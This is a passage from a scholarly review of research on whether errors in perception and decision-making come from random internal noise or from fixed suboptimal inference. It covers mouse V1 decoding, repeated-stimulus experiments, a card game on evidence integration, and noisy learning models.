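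In another laboratory's experiments, mice needed a difference of about 29 degrees. Taken at face value, the ratio of 0.35 to 29 means the animals used about 0.015% of the available information, by the efficiency measure that Tjan and colleagues applied to object recognition. Stringer and colleagues found that neither the stimuli nor the animals' level of arousal explained the gap. In their own discrimination task, variability in V1 did not explain the variability in the mice's choices, and activity related to the choices arose in a network of areas outside the sensory cortex. They concluded that performance is limited by how later parts of the brain decode the signal.

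This is strong evidence against the version of the standard model in which noisy sensory neurons cause most errors, but it doesn't show that the later stages follow a fixed rule. A mouse may read V1 with consistently bad weights, but it may also add random errors after V1 or lose interest in the task. The regression learned from many labeled examples of nearly identical patterns, whereas a mouse may never have needed to tell such patterns apart. Stringer and colleagues suggest that the brain might use the precise signal for something other than reporting orientation.

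A similar problem had arisen in studies of monkeys judging the direction of moving dots. To reconcile the monkeys' choices with the activity of neurons in the motion area MT, Shadlen and colleagues assumed in 1996 that the brain added random "pooling noise" between MT and the motor areas. Later work suggested that monkeys usually stop gathering evidence before the trial ends. Modelers who wrongly assume that the monkeys use all the evidence will need to add noise to explain the monkeys' mistakes. Beck and colleagues predicted that models that included early stopping would not need pooling noise.

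Researchers disagree about whether information in V1 has an upper limit. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* describes recordings of hundreds of V1 neurons in awake mice watching moving stripes. Noise correlations reduced the information even in these fairly small populations, and the way information grew with the number of neurons suggested that information-limiting correlations were present.

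Moosavi and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion when they reanalyzed recordings by Stringer's group. The recordings covered about 17,600 to 21,500 neurons in each of five mice, which passively viewed patterns at orientations between 43 and 47 degrees. The largest components of the noise overlapped with the signal, but not by enough to impose a ceiling on information. In one mouse, information grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 0.52, so doubling the neurons added about 43%, compared with 100% if the neurons had been independent. Information also grew more slowly than it would with independent neurons in the other four mice, but without a ceiling.

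Moosavi and colleagues think that earlier analyses found ceilings on information partly because of the methods used. One method discards the smaller components of the noise, and it produced a ceiling when they applied it to simulated neurons that had none. A curve that levels off can also fit data from a limited number of neurons even if information would keep growing with more neurons.

Their conclusion depends on extending a pattern from about 20,000 neurons to infinitely many, but in a real brain the information must stop growing at some point. As *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* notes, the brain cannot have more information than it receives. Moosavi and colleagues likewise say that the retina and the number of neurons still limit the information. The dispute makes little difference to explaining the mice's behavior, because V1 would be far more precise than their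 choices whether its information had a high limit or none.

### Eye movements and an untried test

Evidence from monkeys' eye movements points to a sensory source instead. In *A sensory source for motor variation* (2005), Osborne, Lisberger and Bialek estimated that sensory errors cause about 92% of the variability in smooth pursuit, the eye movement that follows a moving target. On most trials, the eyes moved much as they should have if the target's motion had been slightly different. A motor error that resembled a misjudged speed would therefore also count toward the 92%.

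More recent recordings support a link between MT and pursuit. *Making sense of a noisy world* (2024) reports that the activity of a population of MT neurons predicted eye velocity on single trials. The correlation was 0.58 when the eyes had just begun to move, 60 milliseconds after the target did, and soon rose above 0.72, which corresponds to about half of the variance. But MT activity would predict the eye movements whether it varied because of random noise or because MT processed the motion badly.

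Beck and colleagues proposed comparing two equally informative stimuli to decide between these explanations, but no published experiment appears to have done this for smooth pursuit. Beck and colleagues also made a related prediction about how people perceive speed. A Bayesian model explains many motion illusions with one adjustable number, which reflects how uncertain the sensory evidence is relative to the observer's expectations. If that uncertainty comes partly from poor processing, it should be much greater for moving dots than for equally informative moving stripes, because the brain's motion filters probably suit stripes better.

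Neither test would be as decisive as Beck and colleagues suggest, because a stimulus that suits MT neurons better may also make their responses change more steeply with direction. In the population formula, doubling every slope in f′ cuts the variance to a quarter, even if the noise in Σ stays the same. A better stimulus could therefore reduce sensory errors on either account. To separate the two, experimenters would also have to measure the neurons' slopes and shared noise for each stimulus.

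### Few neurons and useful randomness

Beck and colleagues accept that the averaging argument also has exceptions. One is a small nervous system, such as an insect's. With 10 neurons instead of 10,000, the variance in the earlier example would be 11, with 10 of that coming from independent noise. Large brains could have the same problem wherever a signal passes through only a few neurons. But Beck and colleagues expect internal noise to be small wherever it could strongly affect behavior.

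Randomness can also be useful, in which case a brain has reason not to average it away. Animals may need it to explore a new environment or learn a movement. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that young songbirds need a circuit in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, to experiment with their songs.

Adding neurons would not remove the variability caused by sampling if each decision used only a few samples and several answers were almost equally probable.

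## Repeating a stimulus to separate fixed from random errors

An experimenter can look for fixed errors without recording neurons by showing someone the same trial twice and checking whether the answer changes. A fixed rule gives the same answer both times, while internal noise sometimes changes it. The experimenter does not announce the repeat, so that people judge the trial afresh instead of recalling their first answer. This repeated-stimulus method is also called double-pass because subjects usually go through a whole set of trials twice.

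The method began in research on hearing, where listeners try to detect a tone hidden in random noise. *Noise power fluctuations and the masking of sine signals* describes how a simple model that measured the energy in the sound did better than human listeners. Researchers could lower the model's performance to the human level by adding internal noise, but they usually had to add as much noise as the sound itself contained, or several times more. Because an added noise term can account for errors from any source, a good fit did not prove that the listeners' errors came from internal noise.

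Researchers can check whether errors are fixed or random by replaying exactly the same noise, known as frozen noise. In 1964, the psychologist David Green studied how consistently listeners judge repeated sounds, and in 1988 Burgess and Colborne applied the idea to vision. People in such experiments typically give the same answer both times on about three trials in four, compared with one in two if they pressed keys at random. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* applies the method to reading, using a task in which people decide whether a string of letters is a word.

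### How often two answers should differ

Suppose that someone answers wrongly on a fraction p of trials. If a fixed rule causes every error, every error comes back and the two answers never differ. If each answer has an independent chance p of being wrong, the first is wrong and the second right with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely. So

P(answers differ) = 2p(1 − p)

If errors are purely random, a person who is wrong 20% of the time should change their answer on 32% of the repeated pairs.

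Most people fall between these benchmarks. Let q be the chance of an error on one particular stimulus, which may be high for some stimuli and low for others. Averaging 2q(1 − q) over all the stimuli gives

P(answers differ) = 2p(1 − p) − 2 × (variance of q across stimuli)

If the probability of an error, q, is 0 for half the stimuli and 0.4 for the rest, the overall error rate p is still 20%, but the person changes their answer on only 24% of the pairs, compared with 32% if q were 0.2 for every stimulus. This 8-point difference measures how strongly the errors depend on the stimulus.

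A shortfall can also appear because some trials are harder than others. Suppose someone makes purely random errors on 10% of easy trials and 40% of hard ones. Their answers will differ on 33% of the pairs, but an experimenter who puts the overall error rate of 25% into the formula will expect 37.5% and conclude that some errors are fixed. Researchers therefore need to calculate the expected rate of disagreement separately for each level of difficulty.

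### One error that returns and one that does not

To turn disagreements into shares of the variability, researchers need a model of what lies behind each answer. White and Burge (2025), in *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis*, write the evidence on the two showings as

D₁ = V + W₁

D₂ = V + W₂

The sign of D determines the choice. V depends only on the stimulus, so it is frozen across the repeats, while the noise W takes a new random value each time. The correlation between D₁ and D₂ is the share of the variance that comes back with the stimulus:

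ρ = variance of V / (variance of V + variance of W)

Nobody can observe D directly, so researchers look for the value of ρ that best reproduces how often the answers agree. When the two options are evenly matched and both terms are Gaussian, the relationship is

P(answers agree) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

Behavior can seem fairly reliable even when as much of the variance is random as fixed. In that case, people agree with themselves on two-thirds of the pairs.

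Instead of ρ, vision researchers often report the ratio of W's standard deviation to V's, as *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* does. A ratio of 1 corresponds to ρ = 0.5 and a ratio of 2 to ρ = 0.2.

The ratio can help test for particular kinds of randomness, such as probability matching. An observer who matches probabilities chooses each option with a probability equal to its posterior probability of being right, as under the softmax rule with β = 1, and so will be inconsistent even without any other noise. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* shows that such an observer would appear to have a ratio of 1.89 when trials are so hard that only 58% of answers can be correct, and 0.93 at 75% correct. The ratios of three human observers stayed roughly constant over that range, so their inconsistency does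 not look like probability matching, at least in this visual task.

### Repeated gambling games

Wang and Wilson applied the method to choices between two slot machines. Each machine paid between 1 and 100 points, and one had a higher average payout. In every game, participants first made four plays on machines the researchers chose, then had either one free choice or six. Several minutes later, participants played the same game again, with the same four instructed plays and payouts.

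The researchers analyzed only the first free choice, because until then they had controlled everything the participant knew about the machines. Of 80 students, they excluded 15 who did no better than chance, although including them did not change the main results. The other 65 each played about 65 pairs of repeated games.

People with six choices left picked the machine with the lower average payout more often than people with one choice left. This can be sensible because they still have time to use what they learn. Earlier studies had called such behavior random exploration, and Wang and Wilson wanted to know how random it was.

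They calculated the 2p(1 − p) benchmark separately for each difference in payouts and each way of dividing the four plays between the machines. In every condition, people sometimes changed their answers, but less often than they would if random errors alone were responsible. Simulated players with only random noise matched the benchmark, so the method did not create the shortfall.

To measure the two components, Wang and Wilson fitted a model in which a player chooses the right-hand machine if ΔQ is positive:

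ΔQ = ΔR + A ΔI + b + n(fixed) + n(random)

- ΔR is the difference between the average payouts seen on the two machines.
- ΔI shows which machine the player knows less about, and A is the value the player puts on learning more.
- b is a preference for one side of the screen.
- n(fixed) is the same both times a game appears.
- n(random) takes a new value each time.

The fixed term includes any consistent response to the payouts that the rest of the model omits, such as giving too much weight to the last payout. To check this, Wang and Wilson left the information term A ΔI out of the model. The estimate of fixed noise rose and the estimate of random noise did not change, as should happen when the model is missing a cause.

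In the full model, the fixed term accounted for 14% of the variance that the other terms left unexplained, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%. Wang and Wilson describe this as at least 14% fixed and at most 86% random, because the method counts consistent causes outside the game as random. The true fixed share could still be well below 14% because of sampling error, as the interval shows.

A fixed share of this size is hard to detect. With evenly matched machines and Gaussian noise, it would lower the rate of disagreement only from 50% to about 45%, and one person's rate over 65 pairs would typically vary by 6 points by chance. Wang and Wilson therefore tested their method on simulated players whose noise they knew. The method recovered the standard deviation of the random noise almost exactly, but its estimate for the fixed noise was only 68% of the true value. They suggest this is because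 each pair of games contains two draws of random noise and only one of fixed noise.

They did not correct their main estimate for this, but a rough correction is possible. Because the 14.25% is a share of variance, the correction divides it by 0.68², which gives 30.8. If the random part stays at 85.75, the fixed share becomes 30.8 / (30.8 + 85.75), or about 26%. The same correction moves the interval to roughly 10% to 47%. The correction assumes that the method underestimates everyone's fixed noise by the same proportion, which may be wrong. Even with the correction, most of the variability in these games is still random.

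Both kinds of noise increased by a similar proportion when players had six choices instead of one. Wang and Wilson point out that both increases could be explained by players caring less about the payouts they have seen. This would shrink ΔR, which has the same effect on choices as enlarging every other term in the equation, so noise may appear to increase when it hasn't. The β of the softmax rule has the same ambiguity, because a low value can mean noisier choices or a weaker response to reward.

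### Judging speed and depth in natural images

In perception experiments, some of the variability that recurs when a stimulus is repeated would occur even in an ideal observer. Different scenes moving at the same speed produce different images, so an ideal observer's speed estimates vary from film to film, and they vary in the same way when the films are repeated. Measuring the effect of suboptimal inference therefore requires knowing how much the ideal observer's estimates would vary.

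Chin and Burge (2020), in *Predicting the Partition of Behavioral Variability in Speed Perception with Naturalistic Stimuli*, built such an observer. They made short films by moving photographs of natural scenes behind a small aperture for a quarter of a second. Three people, two of whom were the researchers, judged which of two films moved faster. Each person judged 3,500 pairs and then judged them all again. The simulated ideal observer used similar films and included the blur of the eye's optics and the slow response of its photoreceptors.

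The argument rests on comparing two fractions:

efficiency = variance of the ideal observer's estimates / variance of the person's estimates

repeat correlation = variance of the person's estimates due to the films / variance of the person's estimates

If people calculate as the ideal observer does and then add noise, the films cause the same variance in their estimates as in the ideal observer's, and the repeat correlation equals the efficiency. A wrong rule would make a person's estimates vary more from film to film than the ideal observer's, and so raise the repeat correlation above the efficiency. In Chin and Burge's simulations, filters with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the best ones made the correlation four times the efficiency.

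The efficiencies of the three people were 0.43, 0.41 and 0.17, and their repeat correlations were 0.45, 0.43 and 0.18. Subtracting one from the other divides each person's variance into three parts:

| Observer | Variation the ideal observer shares | Extra variation from a fixed wrong rule | Variation that does not repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 2% | 55% |
| Second | 41% | 2% | 57% |
| Third | 17% | 1% | 82% |

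These figures depend slightly on how much noise the eye adds. Chin and Burge measured an upper limit for this noise in a separate experiment, in which the same people detected faint stripes. They used that limit in the ideal observer. If the eye adds no noise, the wrong rule could explain more of the gap between people and the ideal observer, but they conclude that it explains at most 15%.

Their study therefore identifies internal noise as the cause, making it the clearest perceptual evidence of this kind against Beck and colleagues. The choice of task limits how far this result generalizes. Beck and colleagues themselves suggested that the brain's motion filters suit natural scenes, so they too might expect a good rule in this task. All three observers had also practiced until they stopped improving, with a tone after each trial indicating whether they were right, so they had ample opportunity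 to correct a bad rule. Chin and Burge likewise expect people to come closest to the ideal with stimuli and tasks that vision evolved to handle.

Chin and Burge also ran the experiment with simple drifting stripes, which differ much less from one trial to the next. As expected, people judged speed more precisely and gave less repeatable answers. With so little variation in the stimulus, the repeat correlation should have fallen to about zero, but it stayed above zero for all three people. Chin and Burge ruled out common effects of trial order, such as reactions to feedback, but did not find the cause.

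White and Burge studied depth perception using small patches cut from 98 pairs of photographs, one for each eye, with laser measurements of the distance at every point. Three people, again including the two researchers, judged which of two patches was farther away. They completed 5,000 different trials twice, then did the same with the patches flattened to remove variation in depth.

In the first experiment, on average, about half the variance in people's judgments recurred when the same stimulus was repeated. Patches with more variation in depth were harder to judge, yet people's answers to them were more repeatable. Flattening the patches made the judgments more precise and less repeatable. Uneven surfaces mainly pushed people toward wrong answers specific to each patch. An experimenter who measured only precision might have concluded instead that these surfaces make depth perception noisier.

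The three people also tended to make the same errors. After White and Burge removed the effect of internal noise, the correlation between two people's responses to individual patches averaged 0.79 for the patches with the most depth variation and 0.59 for those with less. For the flattened patches, it was between 0.5 and 0.6. The people differed in precision mostly because they had different amounts of internal noise.

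White and Burge did not compare these judgments with an ideal observer's, so they cannot say how much of the repeatable half was avoidable. They suggest that people respond alike because evolution has tuned human vision to extract the useful information from natural scenes, but people would also respond alike if they shared a wrong rule. Much of the variability was predictable in principle, but nobody yet had a model that predicted it. White and Burge tried a few simple rules, including averaging the depth over part of the patch or relying on its nearest or farthest point, and each explained less than 1% of the variation in responses.

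### What the method counts as random

The method counts any cause that differs between the two showings as random, even if it is systematic. Wang and Wilson's examples include strategies that span several games, memories of earlier games, where people look and whether they are fidgeting. White and Burge add alertness, motivation and small errors in where the eyes point.

Memory can make people look more consistent than their judgment is, because they may recognize a repeated trial and deliberately give the same answer. Mixing the repeats into a long series of similar trials reduces this risk.

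Some variability that looks random can be traced to states that researchers can measure. Pilipenko, McGowan and Samaha (2026), in *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*, recorded the brain activity of six people as each judged about 6,000 images that might contain faint stripes. People detected the stripes better during one part of the alpha rhythm, which rises and falls about ten times a second. When both showings of an identical image fell in the better half of this cycle, the two answers agreed more often, by about 1 to 2 percentage points. The rhythm therefore explains a little of people's inconsistency, but far too little to predict most changes of answer.

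### When a wrong rule amplifies noise

Repeating a stimulus shows whether variation returns, but not whether a better rule would have removed it. Suppose two channels estimate the same quantity without bias, one with an error variance of 1 and the other with an error variance of 9. The combined estimate has a variance of 0.9 with the best weights (0.9 and 0.1) and 2.5 with equal weights. Using equal weights thus causes 64% of the variance, as in the polling example, where the variances had the same ratio.

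That share does not depend on where the errors come from, but the repeat correlation does. External errors are part of the stimulus and come back with it, while internal errors take new values:

| Source of the errors | Repeat correlation with equal weights | Repeat correlation with the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| External in both channels | 1 | 1 |
| Internal in both channels | 0 | 0 |
| External in the better channel, internal in the worse | 0.1 | 0.9 |
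| Internal in the better channel, external in the worse | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In the first row, people give the same answer both times, and in the second, the errors in their two answers are independent. Yet equal weights cause 64% of the variance in both rows, and correcting the weights would not change either correlation. In the third row, correcting the weights would raise the fixed share from 10% to 90% without changing the noise in either channel.

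A low repeat correlation is therefore consistent with Beck and colleagues' argument, since their striped-pattern example involves this kind of amplified internal noise. A high correlation is not evidence for their argument, because an ideal observer's responses to external variation also repeat.

Adding an ideal observer, as Chin and Burge did, solves the problem when the errors are external. In the first row, a person with equal weights would have an efficiency of 0.9/2.5, or 0.36, and a repeat correlation of 1. The gap between these two values would show that the weights are wrong. In the second row, none of the variation recurs when the stimulus is repeated, so there is nothing to compare with the ideal observer's response to that stimulus.

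Chin and Burge acknowledge that a rule could amplify early noise without changing the response to the films, and that their method could not distinguish this amplified noise from noise added later. They consider such a rule highly unlikely, given what is known about early vision. Their films still exclude many bad rules, because a filter that amplifies noise will usually also respond too much to irrelevant differences between scenes.

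But this test can miss a wrong rule that acts after the early stages. Suppose two channels respond identically to every film and differ only in their internal noise. Any weights that add up to one give the same response to the films, but equal weights let through more noise than weights that favor the less noisy channel. People would use equal weights if they did not know which channel was noisier, and Herce Castañón and colleagues argue that people overlook noise that arises after early sensory encoding. To detect the mistake, researchers would have to measure each channel's noise separately, or change that noise and check whether the weights change too.

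## Random error in combining evidence

Repeating a stimulus shows whether an error recurs, but not whether it arose in sensing, inference or response selection. Drugowitsch and colleagues designed a card game that could show both.

### A card game with a known best answer

Participants watched a sequence of 2 to 16 striped patterns, or "cards", shown at about three per second. All the cards in a sequence came from the same deck, and participants had to say which one. In the two-deck version, the decks' average tilts were −45 and 45 degrees from vertical. In the three-deck version, they were −60, 0 and 60 degrees. The tilts varied so widely that any deck could produce any card. A colored ring around the cards showed which tilts were typical of each deck, and participants learned the true deck after every answer.

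For each card, an ideal observer gives each deck a score:

score = κ cos(2(θ − μ))

Here θ is the card's tilt, μ is the deck's average tilt and κ measures how tightly the deck's cards cluster around that average. With two decks, κ was 0.5, and the difference between the two scores simplifies to sin(2θ). A card tilted by 45 degrees adds 1 to the running total, a vertical card adds nothing, and a card tilted by −20 degrees subtracts 0.64. The observer chooses the first deck if the final total is positive and the second if negative.

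A card from the first deck adds only 0.24 on average, so a single card is weak evidence. Even the ideal observer is right only about 75% of the time after four cards, and a little over 90% of the time after 16. Participants also did better with longer sequences, but they always fell well short of the ideal.

### How noise enters the running total

The three kinds of noise enter this calculation as follows:

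- **Sensory noise** changes the tilt before the observer scores it, so the score becomes κ cos(2(θ + e − μ)), where e is a random error in degrees. This error matters most for cards near vertical or horizontal, where a small change in tilt has the largest effect on the score.
- **Inference noise** adds a separate random error to each deck's score, κ cos(2(θ − μ)) + e, or to each running total whenever a new card comes in. The second version fitted the data better, but the two are hard to tell apart because they differ by only one error per sequence.
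- **Selection noise** adds one random error to each deck's final total.

The variances of independent errors add. If inference noise adds an error with a variance of 0.25 for each card, the total error variance is 1 after 4 cards and 4 after 16 cards. Sensory noise accumulates in the same way. Selection noise with a variance of 1 would have much the same effect after 4 cards, but its variance would still be 1 after 16 cards, because the observer chooses only once.

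Accuracy can still improve with longer sequences under all three kinds of noise. The evidence for the right deck grows in proportion to the number of cards, while the standard deviation of accumulating noise grows only with the square root of that number.

In the first experiment, the variability of the 22 participants' choices around the ideal observer's choices increased almost linearly with the number of cards, a pattern that selection noise alone cannot produce.

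### Ruling out poor eyesight

Drugowitsch and colleagues had to assume that participants had very poor eyesight to explain the same data by sensory noise alone. Participants would have needed a difference of 19.0 degrees to tell two tilts apart 75% of the time in the two-deck version, and 23.4 degrees in the three-deck version. People can normally detect differences of a few degrees, and their eyesight should not depend on the number of decks.

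A second experiment, with 17 new participants, measured eyesight directly. On half the trials, a tone played with the last card signaled that participants should judge only that card, which was within 8 degrees of the boundary between the decks. Their threshold was 2.4 degrees. The threshold would have had to be 21.0 degrees to explain their choices on the other trials. Misjudging a card by 2.4 degrees changes its contribution to the total by at most 0.08, compared with up to 0.72 for an error of 21 degrees.

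Drugowitsch and colleagues then fitted a model with all three kinds of noise to the two-deck data. They also simulated how often each kind, acting alone, would make a person depart from the ideal observer's choice:

| Source | Share of excess variability, first experiment | Share of excess variability, second experiment | Choices changed, first experiment | Choices changed, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
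| Sensing | 6% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Inference | 89% | 96% | 13% | 16% |
| Selection | 6% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

On simulated players, the method correctly identified inference noise 90% of the time and the other two kinds of noise more than 99% of the time. Its rare mistakes would therefore make inference look less important than it is.

The 89% and 96% figures include all errors of inference, both random ones and systematic ones, such as always giving too much weight to the last card.

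### How much of the error returned

The third experiment, with 18 participants, separated fixed errors from random ones. Each sequence of 4, 8 or 12 cards appeared again about seven minutes later on average, and no participant reported noticing the repetition.

Fixed errors accounted for 33% of the excess variability with two decks and 37% with three, so about two-thirds was random. That random portion includes errors in sensing and selection, which together made up less than 10% of the total. Drugowitsch and colleagues measured people's deviations from an ideal observer who had seen the same cards, so the fixed share contains only mistakes.

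To identify the fixed errors, the researchers also showed each sequence in a different order, or with every tilt reflected around the deck's average. Neither change affects the total evidence, so an ideal observer's answer should stay the same. People agreed with their first answers less often after either change. They gave too much weight to recent cards and to tilts close to vertical or horizontal. These two biases explained 72% of the fixed error with two decks and 46% with three.

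A noise-free observer gains about 0.085 bits of information from each card in the two-deck game, where one bit would reveal the deck. The loss from random error is given as 29% of this in the paper's text and about 25% in a figure caption, out of a total loss of about 40%. The loss cannot be divided uniquely between fixed and random errors, because information does not fall in proportion to the noise. By either estimate, a person loses roughly as much information to random error as they would by missing one card in every three or four.

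### Checks for drift and lapses

A rule that gradually changed during the session would count as random error. Drugowitsch and colleagues checked for such drift. Accuracy, the amount of noise and the two biases were similar in the first and second halves of the session. People were also no more consistent when the repeat came soon than when it came late, although the middle half of the gaps ranged from about 3 to 12 minutes.

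These checks are good evidence against slow drift, but they could miss faster changes. If someone switched strategy every few trials, they would be no more likely to use the same strategy on a trial repeated after 3 minutes than on one repeated after 12. The researchers did test one fast influence, the previous trial. People leaned slightly toward the deck that had just been correct, but this accounted for only 7% of the fixed error with two decks and 1% with three.

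Lapses of attention do not explain the result either. The models allowed for a fraction of trials on which people answered at random, and the estimated fraction was close to zero. Accuracy stayed steady, so fatigue and a lack of short-term practice are also unlikely explanations. Whether weeks of practice would make people more precise is still unknown.

### What this means for the 2012 claim

In the card game, consistent wrong rules account for a third of the behavioral variability, which contradicts the view that they cause most of it. A rough correction gives a similar share, 26%, for Wang and Wilson's gambling games, so results from two quite different tasks suggest that the error is mostly random.

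Although Beck and colleagues could reply that their claim concerns complex tasks, they also expected people to come close to the ideal in simple ones. This task only required people to score some tilts and add up the scores, yet they lost about 40% of the information in each card. The result also poses a problem for Beck and colleagues' averaging argument. Drugowitsch and colleagues agree that the noise of single neurons probably averages out, and they interpret their estimate as a measure of the precision of large groups of neurons. This interpretation requires noise that many neurons share, which the 2012 simulation left out.

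One prediction is that wrong models matter more as tasks become more complex. People's choices were noisier with three decks than with two, but the random and fixed parts grew in the same proportion. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because a third deck adds little of the complexity involved in recognizing a car or separating a mixture of odors.

Wrong models were also unusually unlikely to impair choices in this game. Suppose a participant believes that κ is half its true value, so that the decks seem less distinct than they are. With two decks, this halves every score and the final total, but the total keeps its sign, so a noise-free participant would make the same choices. In many other tasks, a false belief about the strength of the evidence would change the answer.

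If the participant's calculations are noisy, however, the same false belief matters. It halves the scores but not the noise, so the noise has twice the effect. Because the analysis assumed that people knew the true κ, it would report a standard deviation twice as large as the real one. The analysis of repeated sequences would count all of this noise as random, as it would other amplified noise. The two-thirds is therefore the share of the excess variability that did not recur when sequences were repeated, and better beliefs might have removed some of it.

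Noise may explain some of the fixed errors. Favoring recent cards would be a mistake in a noiseless calculation, but Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest that it makes sense if each step adds noise, because the latest evidence has gone through the fewest steps.

*Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating* (Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart, 2022) describes a similar policy. People judging a sequence of noisy images ignored up to a third of them, updating their beliefs only when an image seemed reliable enough. This made them more accurate because each update would have added noise of its own, although ignoring evidence would hurt an observer who updated without error.

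### Searching for a target

Stengård and van den Berg analyzed visual search in a similar way. Thirty people looked at four ellipses and decided whether one was a target. The target usually tilted the opposite way from the others. The display lasted either 67 milliseconds or until the person answered. In most conditions, the ellipses' tilts varied at random, so even a perfect observer with unlimited time would make mistakes.

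Sensitivity measures how well people distinguished displays with a target from those without. It was on average 18.1% below that of an ideal observer with the same sensory noise. With unlimited time, calculation errors caused 92.6% of the total performance loss and sensory noise caused the rest. With brief displays, calculation errors caused 27.0%. The 89% from the card game therefore does not apply generally. Drugowitsch and colleagues showed clear patterns one at a time, which limited sensory error.

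The estimates also depend on the model's limits on sensory noise and lapse rate. When Stengård and van den Berg removed these limits, the estimated shortfall dropped from 18.1% to 11.7%, and the estimated lapse rate rose from 3.7% to 13.7%. For some people, the estimated lapse rate exceeded 50%, which is hard to believe.

Sanborn and colleagues cite Stengård and van den Berg's study as extending the evidence for computational noise to visual search. But Stengård and van den Berg did not repeat displays, so their study does not show that the errors were random. The 92.6% may include any mixture of fixed and random errors.

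Other search experiments have found no shortfall. Zhang and Geisler (2025), in *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, compared people with an ideal observer that assumes the evidence from each location is independent. People did slightly better than this observer, partly because noise in the visual system is correlated across locations, which can make a target easier to pick out. Zhang and Geisler also found that simple, fixed rules perform almost optimally. At least in their task, neither a crude rule nor noisy inference seems to have hurt people's performance much.

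### Learning what things are worth

In the card game, noise affects a total that people discard after each choice. In learning, it can affect estimates that people carry forward. Findling, Skvortsova and colleagues studied this in 2019 with choices between options whose payouts changed over time. Standard models assume that a person updates the estimated value of an option by an exact rule, and then chooses with some randomness. Findling and colleagues added noise to the update:

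new value = old value + α × (payout − old value) + e

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves toward each new payout, and the random error e tends to be larger when the update is larger. If the old estimate is 50, the payout is 70 and α is 0.5, the new estimate should be 60. A person whose noisy update gives 66 will overvalue the option until later payouts correct the estimate, whereas an error in selection affects only one choice.

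In a model with exact learning, choices of the apparently worse option count as exploration or random selection, but the person may have chosen the option that seemed better according to their own noisy estimates. Findling and colleagues concluded that most such choices came from noise in learning. In slides for a 2024 seminar at the Collège de France, Valentin Wyart, who worked on both studies, put the share due to errors of inference at 61%, compared with 89% for the card game. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, and widening of the pupils both helped predict the variability in learning.

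Noise in learning and noise in choosing can also change independently. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* reports that in one of three conditions, people chose more variably but learned more precisely than in the other two. A model with exact learning and a softmax choice rule has only β to describe both changes, so it could not separate them.

Some learning errors, however, are systematic, which is the kind Beck and colleagues had in mind. If payouts vary more from trial to trial while the underlying averages stay the same, each payout is less informative and people should learn more slowly. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (2025) found that people correctly learned faster when the averages changed often, but did not generally slow down when payouts became noisier. When the averages were fairly stable, noisier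 payouts even made people learn faster, as though they mistook noise for real change.

### Noise as a result of sampling

Drugowitsch and colleagues do not know what causes inference noise. Showing the cards faster should make people more precise if the noise builds up while the brain holds the running total in memory, and less precise if the brain struggles to process cards in quick succession. They also mention a third possible cause, that the brain works with random samples.

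Sanborn and colleagues favor this last explanation. Suppose a gardener who sees a bushy tail cannot calculate the 69% probability that the animal is a fox, but can imagine possible animals in proportion to their probabilities. A gardener who imagines one animal (one sample) will answer "fox" 69% of the time, as under the softmax rule with β = 1. If the gardener follows the majority of several samples, the answer will be "fox" 77% of the time with 3 samples and 91% with 11. With enough samples the answer would almost always be "fox", but each sample takes time.

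Stengård and van den Berg tested a simple version of this in visual search. A model that drew independent samples and followed the majority fitted people's answers better than perfect inference did, but worse than their model with a general error in the calculation. Simple sampling therefore cannot explain all of the shortfall.

Sanborn and colleagues propose a more elaborate process called Markov chain Monte Carlo, which statisticians use to explore complicated probability distributions. It starts from one hypothesis, makes a small random change, and tends to keep the change if the new hypothesis is more probable. Each sample therefore resembles the one before. In the version they favor, several such searches run at once and sometimes swap their current hypotheses, producing occasional large jumps.

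Their main evidence comes from the pattern of errors when people make many estimates in a row. In one experiment, people tried to press a key every three seconds. The distribution of changes from one interval to the next was heavy-tailed, meaning that most changes were small but very large ones were more common than in a bell curve. Changes so rare that a bell curve would put them three standard deviations from the average were actually about five away.

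The errors also depended on one another. People's intervals drifted, staying long or short for many presses in a row, and large changes tended to follow other large changes. Sampling with several linked searches produces all of these features, whereas independent Gaussian noise produces none. But Sanborn and colleagues note that this kind of sampling may not produce tails as heavy as people's unless the distribution it samples from is itself heavy-tailed.

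This evidence counts against simple Gaussian noise more clearly than it supports sampling, because other processes, for example slow changes in alertness, could also make successive errors similar. Most of this evidence comes from estimates of times and prices, while the main evidence for inference noise comes from choices between a few options, which reveal little about the shape of the noise. When Drugowitsch and colleagues simulated heavy-tailed noise, their method still correctly identified the stage it came from, so their results are compatible with either Gaussian or heavy-tailed noise.

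The card game also showed no sign of the slow drift seen in time estimates. If errors persisted for minutes, people should have given the same answer more often when the two showings were close together, but they did not. Drift lasting only a few trials could still have gone undetected. Sanborn and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet applied their full model to the perceptual tasks that revealed computational noise.

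They also argue that randomness is useful because it lets the mind leave one plausible interpretation and discover another. In *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, Findling and Wyart (2024) found that moderate noise in the calculations of simulated neural networks helped the networks handle kinds of uncertainty absent from their training. This gives some support to the idea that noise can help, but it does not show that human brains sample, because the noise in the networks did not come from sampling.

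## Estimating the wrong model a subject is using

Repeating a trial can show that an error recurs, but not what mistake causes it. The experimenter must also be able to replay the trial exactly, which is rarely possible when the subject is moving. Each turn of a steering wheel changes what the driver sees next, so no two drives give the same input. Another method is to work out which beliefs would make a subject's actions sensible, and then measure how much error remains.

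### From actions back to beliefs

Inverse rational control means fitting the rewards and the possibly wrong world model under which a subject's actions would be optimal. Suppose that a person sees a target, which then disappears, and has to ride a cart to the place where it was. The cart travels at 1 meter per second for as long as the person holds down a button. These invented figures, in meters, describe three rides:

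| Distance to target | Distance traveled | Error | Distance traveled if the speed were 0.8 | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.6 | +0.6 | 2.08 | +0.08 |
| 4.0 | 4.9 | +0.9 | 3.92 | −0.08 |
| 6.0 | 7.5 | +1.5 | 6.00 | 0 |

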